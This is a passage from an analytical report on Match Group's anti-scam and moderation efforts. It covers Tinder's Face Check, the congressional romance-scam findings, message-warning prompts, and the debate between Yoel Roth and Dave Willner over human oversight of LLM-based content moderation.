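The obvious objection is privacy, since people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. Match says it deletes the videos, encrypts the face data and stores it in a form that nobody can turn back into a picture. According to GASA's article, Match also does not retain biometric data "long term", but that is hard to reconcile with the stored face map described in Match's own release. Tinder couldn't recognise a banned user a year later if it had kept nothing, so users who want the duplicate search have to accept some storage.

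That requires trust, and Match has a poor record on personal data. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a settlement over claims that Match's app OkCupid had shared users' information with a third party despite promising to protect it. The order bars the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, including photos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November Ireland's regulator announced an €11 million fine because Tinder's download tool left out some of the data it held on users. Neither case was about Face Check, but outsiders must rely mostly on what the company says about how it treats the face maps.

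Critics also ask whether the check works against determined fraudsters. In April 2026, reports appeared of fake profiles that had passed verification. They don't contradict the 60% figure, which leaves 40% of the original exposure in place. Match had promised "meaningful obstacles" for bad actors, not that none would get through, and Roth has said that no single technology will solve the problem of synthetic media. But users may trust a verified profile more, so each fake that passes could do more harm than an unverified one.

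Match has also partnered with World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. World offers proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a unique human. It scans a person's irises and issues a digital credential that they can use on other services. Face Check ties an account to the face in its photos, whereas World's credential is meant to show that its holder hasn't already signed up as somebody else.

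This requires users to trust a second company with their biometrics. World says that a service such as Tinder receives confirmation that a user is unique, but not the iris scan or the user's name. That answers part of the privacy objection, but it does little to stop scam compounds, which have plenty of real people whose irises they could scan. A person could also sell or lend a credential, and the service would still receive confirmation that the user is a unique human.

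### What Congress found

Hassan and Blackburn's letter of 24 September 2025 opened the Joint Economic Committee's investigation, and the committee published its report on 13 October 2026. Nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with Tinder and Hinge users in the first nine months of 2025, and almost 500,000 of them went on to exchange contact details, according to Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026), which carries an NBC News story. "Other bad actors" is a broad category, and many of these accounts probably never took any money. But scammers move targets off the app by exchanging contact details, so the smaller number may be more worrying.

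The committee also found that the median scammer's profile on Tinder received over 700% more views in December 2025 than in May 2024. Baller Alert's *Tinder Romance Scams* reports that views before a ban rose from fewer than 70 to more than 500 over that period. Bahamonde (2026), in *Casi 1,5 millones de estafadores hicieron match en las app de citas*, says the rise is worldwide.

One possible cause is Tinder's recommendations. Hassan and Blackburn had suggested in their letter that an algorithm might treat a scammer's eager replies as a sign of compatibility. They cited a 2012 study in which some dating recommendation systems favoured fraudulent users because they always responded positively. Another possible cause is slow detection, because an account that stays up longer gets more views. Internal documents from the second half of 2025 showed that Tinder had not updated most of its scam-detection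 models in years. An AI safety researcher told the committee that Tinder should retrain them at least monthly.

The dates matter when comparing these findings with Match's claims for Face Check:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Starting point for the rise in scammers' profile views |
| January–September 2025 | Nearly 1.5 million bad actors match with users |
| 22 October 2025 | Match announces Face Check's expansion across the United States |
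| December 2025 | Face Check becomes mandatory for new American users; the profile-view data end |
| Early 2026 | Tinder introduces a newer model for detecting scammers |

The 1.5 million matches came before the national rollout, so apart from the pilots, they show how bad the problem was without Face Check and can't show that it failed. The profile-view figure covers a period that ended just as the check became mandatory for new American users, so it is also weak evidence of the effect there.

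The two sets of numbers can also both be true. If the number of scammers fell by 95% while each remaining scammer received eight times as many views, total views of scammers would fall by 60%. There is no evidence that this happened, but it shows why a rise in views for the median scammer doesn't refute a fall in overall exposure. A count of matches for the first nine months of 2026, made the same way as the committee's, would be a much better test.

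Roth, whom the investigators had interviewed, said that the report "mischaracterizes" Match's work and that the company had made the largest safety advances in its history. Match also says that much of the work, including Face Check, was under way before the investigation. That is plausible, since the national rollout began only four weeks after the senators' letter and pilots came earlier. A Match official also called the claim that some old detection models had gone years without an update "false and misleading", but this is less convincing because the committee took the claim from Match's own documents.

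Hassan credits the new measures with "dramatically reducing" matches with scammers but argues that gaps remain. The Romance Scam Prevention Act, signed into law on 20 October 2026, addresses one of them. Shiel reports that it will require dating services to notify anyone who has communicated with an account they ban for fraud. The warning could reach someone who has been talking to the scammer on another app for weeks, when a check at sign-up can no longer help.

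## Using AI to moderate

Face Check can show that a Tinder user is a real person, but real people also send abusive messages. Match Group uses AI on those messages too, mostly to ask users a question before anyone gets punished. Roth has explained the purpose of this feature clearly, but he has said less about how people should supervise AI that makes decisions by itself. The best guide to what he might want is an essay he wrote in 2023, before he joined Match.

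### "Are You Sure?"

Tinder uses software to check messages before they go out. If a draft looks abusive or overly sexual, the app asks the sender, "Are You Sure?" The sender can change the message or send it anyway. When a message that looks harmful arrives, the app can ask the recipient, "Does This Bother You?" and offer a way to report it. According to Match Group's *Tinder Introduces Are You Sure?* (2021), the company built the original model from members' past reports.

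Match Group's *Noelle and Rian* reproduces an interview that Roth gave the Financial Times in early 2025, about a year after he joined the company. He said that much of Match's safety work, especially for men, aimed at "driving behavioural change", and that staff thought of the problem as "too much, too soon". He also said that young people who are new to dating need help understanding what respectful behaviour is. This makes the prompt closer to teaching than to enforcement. Prompting also suits an imperfect model, because an innocent user who is prompted by mistake only has to tap once more, rather than losing their account to a mistaken ban.

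Match said at the time that a fifth of people who receive a prompt reconsider. In a 2025 submission, Match Group told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that Tinder had shown the prompt 250 million times in the first half of 2024 and that users changed their behaviour 17% of the time. That is about 42 million changes, leaving more than 200 million prompts that made no difference.

The 17% result is hard to judge because the submission doesn't include how many of the flagged messages were really abusive. If half the prompts were false alarms that users rightly ignored, about a third of the people writing abuse heeded the prompt, but if nearly all the flags were correct, most of them ignored it. Some users may also have reworded insults to get them past the software.

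According to the 2021 release, inappropriate language also fell by more than 10% in early tests, and people who had seen the prompt were less likely to be reported over the next month. The prompt may have a lasting effect, but someone whose message gets flagged on an unusually bad day would probably behave better afterwards anyway, and the release mentions no comparison group. Reports of inappropriate messages rose by 46% with "Does This Bother You?", and Match counts this as a success because the feature is meant to encourage reporting.

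The software behind these figures probably wasn't an LLM. Match told Ofcom that it was increasingly using machine learning for its prompts because keyword matching could miss harmful behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026) reports that Tinder announced LLM versions of both prompts on 12 March 2026. An LLM can take account of tone and context, so it might catch a threatening message that contains no rude words. Tinder also planned to blur harmful messages until the recipient chose to see them, and Global Dating Insights reported that worldwide tests would start the following month. All the results above predate these changes.

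### What human supervision could mean

According to EqualAI's summary of its podcast interview, Roth wants AI to support trust and safety staff under human supervision, and decisions about users to be fair, consistent and accurate. The wording is EqualAI's and doesn't specify how much supervision he wants. He was more specific in an April 2026 interview with Leong, saying that as companies automate more decisions, safety staff become "auditors and overseers of automated decisions" and have to engineer solutions to the problems they find.

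Using AI to support moderators could be quite different from having people audit its decisions. In a supporting role, AI might sort the queue and suggest an answer while a person decides each case. An auditor usually reviews a decision after it has taken effect. Suppose a model makes a million decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong, and staff check a random 1%. They will review 10,000 decisions and find about 200 mistakes, which is plenty to learn where the model goes wrong. The other 19,800 mistakes will stand unless users appeal.

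Auditing therefore needs a good appeals process, and Match is looking to automate some of that too. The company's 2026 job notice, Workway's *Staff AI Engineer, Trust & Safety Operations*, is for an engineer to lead AI automation across moderation, appeals and customer support. The notice requires human oversight, but if one model bans a user and another rejects the appeal, a person may never look at the case.

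### Roth's argument against legalism

Fairness and consistency can also conflict, as Roth discusses in his 2023 Lawfare essay. He argues that platforms came to run moderation like a court, with increasingly detailed rules, respect for precedent and strict limits on evidence. He calls this legalism and illustrates it with two decisions at Twitter.

On 8 September 2019 the media personality Chrissy Teigen called Donald Trump a "pussy ass bitch", after he had called her the "filthy mouthed wife" of the musician John Legend. Anika Collier Navaroli, formerly of Twitter's safety policy team, later testified that the White House had asked for the tweet's removal. Because of the three-insult rule, Twitter's staff had to count the insults in the tweet. Roth used the sentence diagramming he had learned in elementary school and concluded that the first word modified the second and the second modified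 the third, which made a single insult. Twitter left the tweet up, partly for that reason and partly because it usually allowed harsh criticism of public figures.

The result was defensible even though the reasoning was absurd. Roth thinks the second decision, about Libs of TikTok posts on hospitals, was simply wrong. The posts accused doctors who treated transgender children of being "groomers". Twitter's rules banned that accusation against transgender people, a protected category, but doctors weren't protected. Roth and many of his colleagues argued that attacking doctors for providing this care amounted to attacking the children. They could also point to the bomb threats that followed the posts. But one executive liked to keep the analysis "within the four walls of the tweet", and the tweets alone didn't clearly break the rules. Roth's team recommended a ban, but their superiors overruled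 them.

Roth acknowledges that the executives' worry was reasonable. If moderators can look past the written rules to punish one account, they can do it to others, and users lose their protection against a moderator's whims. Roth doesn't think replacing rules with common sense would solve this. The largest Mastodon server had only 45 words of rules, compared with Facebook's 18,882, but newer services were already adding detail because users wanted to know why a service had banned someone.

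Roth proposes a public editor, a role borrowed from newspapers. The editor would work inside the company but be independent enough to criticise it. They would also explain its hardest decisions to users and press staff to respond to complaints. As an example of the openness he wants, Roth cites Twitter's post about banning Trump, which was a lightly edited copy of the safety team's internal reasoning.

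The usual objection to a public editor is scale, since nobody could explain each of billions of decisions. Roth replies that the editor needs to explain only the benchmark cases that reveal how a company makes decisions, and that other staff already handle the mass of complaints. He admits that the job would attract harassment and make company lawyers nervous. Roth's answer works well for a case like Trump's but offers much less to an ordinary user whose ban interests nobody else, and automated mistakes mostly affect such users.

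Roth was still concerned about openness in July 2025, when he told Revolution.Social that newer open networks had taken a "pretty big backslide" on transparency. Perez (2025), in *Twitter’s former Trust and Safety head details the challenges*, reports that he complained that posts on many of these networks vanish without any notice to the user. Roth's own employer, Match, also has a poor record on transparency. The Markup (2025) found that it had still not released a promised transparency report by February 2025. The delay began long before Roth arrived, but by then he had been in charge of safety for almost a year.

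### Giving the three-insult rule to an LLM

Roth doesn't discuss automation in the Lawfare essay, so any lesson for LLMs drawn from it is an inference. The Teigen tweet is useful for a thought experiment because the rule, its purpose and the human decision are all documented.

If Twitter gave an LLM only the tweet and the three-insult rule, the model would have to decide whether three rude words make three insults. It would remove the tweet if it counted words, but leave it up if it followed Roth's grammar. The rule doesn't settle the question, so the answer could depend on small details of the prompt. Twitter could add a sentence saying that a noun and its modifiers count as one insult, and the model would then probably leave up every tweet of this kind. That would be consistent, but a harasser could write a long string of abuse as one noun phrase and stay within the rule.

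Now suppose Twitter tells the model that the rule was meant to keep the company out of petty quarrels and save its intervention for more serious hostility. It also tells the model that Trump had insulted Teigen first and that the company tolerates harsh criticism of public figures. The model would very likely leave the tweet up, and its reasons would be better than an argument about grammar. But Twitter's public policy was meant to stop people degrading others, and a model that gave this purpose more weight might remove the tweet, so someone at the company still has to decide which purpose matters more.

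For the Libs of TikTok posts, by contrast, an LLM given only the written policy would probably have found no violation, as the executives did. If it had also been given the policy's purpose and news of the bomb threats, its decision might well have matched Roth's.

A model can't be held accountable for its decisions, but the policy writer who chose the wording of its instructions, the manager who deployed the system and the executives who approved it could be. A public editor could publish the instructions alongside the decision, which would at least show what the company had instructed the model to do. An LLM would also have no information about a White House request unless someone included it in the prompt. That removes one opportunity for political pressure, though officials could still pressure the people who write the instructions.

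### The case for letting LLMs decide

Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. He thinks the main problem with moderation is that people are bad at applying rules, whatever the rules are. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) argued in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that LLMs could "revolutionize the economics of content moderation" if companies planned for the models' limitations.

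Willner gave his evidence in a talk at Harvard that March, transcribed in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024). Facebook once asked 12 employees with a year's experience to decide separately which images they should report as child sexual abuse material. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Moderators also get tired, forget the rules and leave. Airbnb's outsourced safety staff stayed for about nine months on average. Older AI systems learn to copy moderators' decisions, including the mistakes, and need thousands of new examples whenever a policy changes. An LLM can read the current policy each time it judges a post. Willner said he and a couple of engineers needed only a week or two to get GPT-4 to match his own decisions more than 90% of the time.

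The 40% measures agreement among 12 people on one difficult subject, while the 90% measures a model's agreement with one of the people who had set it up. The 90% also depends on the mix of posts. If nine in ten of the test posts were harmless, a model that approved everything would have scored 90%. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would almost certainly do better.

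Willner's point about explanations is directly relevant to Roth's concerns. A moderator who made a thousand decisions yesterday can rarely say why they made a particular one, whereas an LLM can record a reason every time. Willner concedes that these may be only "reason-shaped answers", which don't necessarily show how the model reached its decision. Even so, they would give a public editor much more to examine than most moderators' records do.

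Roth and Willner are closer than this contrast might suggest. In his talk, Willner wondered whether a text box might one day discuss a post with the user before they publish it, an idea he called "maybe creepy". Tinder's prompt is a simple version of this. About six months into his job at Match, Roth said on Thorn's *Safe Space* that he and Willner were part of a group building a hub for free safety tools.

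Companies have since moved in the direction Willner predicted. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Meta began using LLMs for second opinions on some content and that TikTok announced it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* (2025) criticises the results. Willner now has a commercial interest in AI moderation, having co-founded Zentropi, which develops AI for classifying content. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) calls interpreting policy the hardest part of the work, harder than scale, and Roth had much the same difficulty with the Teigen tweet.

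### Do LLMs follow the written rules?

In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) doubt that an LLM applies a policy as written. They draw on the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule because it settles in advance what is allowed, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because someone has to judge each case. Facebook's hate speech policy became more like a set of rules over the years, at least until 2025, but they argue that its AI enforcement works more like a standard. In effect, the model applies a vast number of tiny, context-specific rules that nobody wrote or approved, which they call "rules by the millions".

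If Keydar and colleagues are right, Willner can't assume that a model follows a policy just because the policy is in its prompt. Their argument is also awkward for Roth, who wanted moderators to have more discretion in cases like Libs of TikTok. An LLM may exercise a lot of discretion in ways that an auditor would struggle to see. But Keydar and colleagues' argument is a legal one based on a single company's policies, and it doesn't establish how often a model's decisions depart from the written rules.

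Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of abuse. In the tests by Gressel and colleagues, Llama Guard, a filter that is itself an LLM, caught nearly all the tax scams but no romance-baiting. A company that had tested it only on tax scams would have thought it worked very well. Willner could fairly reply that Llama Guard was applying general safety categories, and that a dating company would write a policy on romance scams for its model to follow. The company would still have to test the model on romance scams before relying on it.

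People who work in the field expect generative AI to help both attackers and defenders. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held six-hour workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The participants expected attackers to get ahead at first and defenders to catch up later. They hoped to use generative AI for investigations and user support as well as detection, and to spare moderators some of the most distressing material. The researchers also found that the five fields differ enough to need their own solutions, which is a reason not to use one model the same way in all of them. The workshops gathered informed expectations rather than measurements, and four of the five researchers work at Google, which develops such models.

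### The cost for small services

Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store, and he and Chakrabarti were trying to train smaller, cheaper models for the job. Willner thought such systems might finally make moderation workable on federated platforms, which already lack basic tools. Roth is more pessimistic, telling Revolution.Social that "compute costs stack up" when a service runs machine-learning models to find harmful content, and that the economics of safety work on federated platforms "never quite added up".

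Roth's example was IFTAS, an organisation that built moderation tools for federated networks and provided access to tools against child sexual abuse material. Perez reports that it ran out of money and had to shut down many of its projects in 2025. Roth said that he and IFTAS had seen this coming for two years. Computing was part of the trouble, but so was the reliance on volunteers, who do most of this work and eventually have families to support and bills to pay.

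If checking a post cost a twentieth of a cent, a server with 20,000 posts a day would pay $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. That is a trivial sum for Match, but a volunteer running a server might need donations to cover it. Cheaper models would lower the bill, and the free tools that Roth and Willner were working on would save each server from building its own. The server would still need someone with the time to audit the model's decisions and hear appeals.
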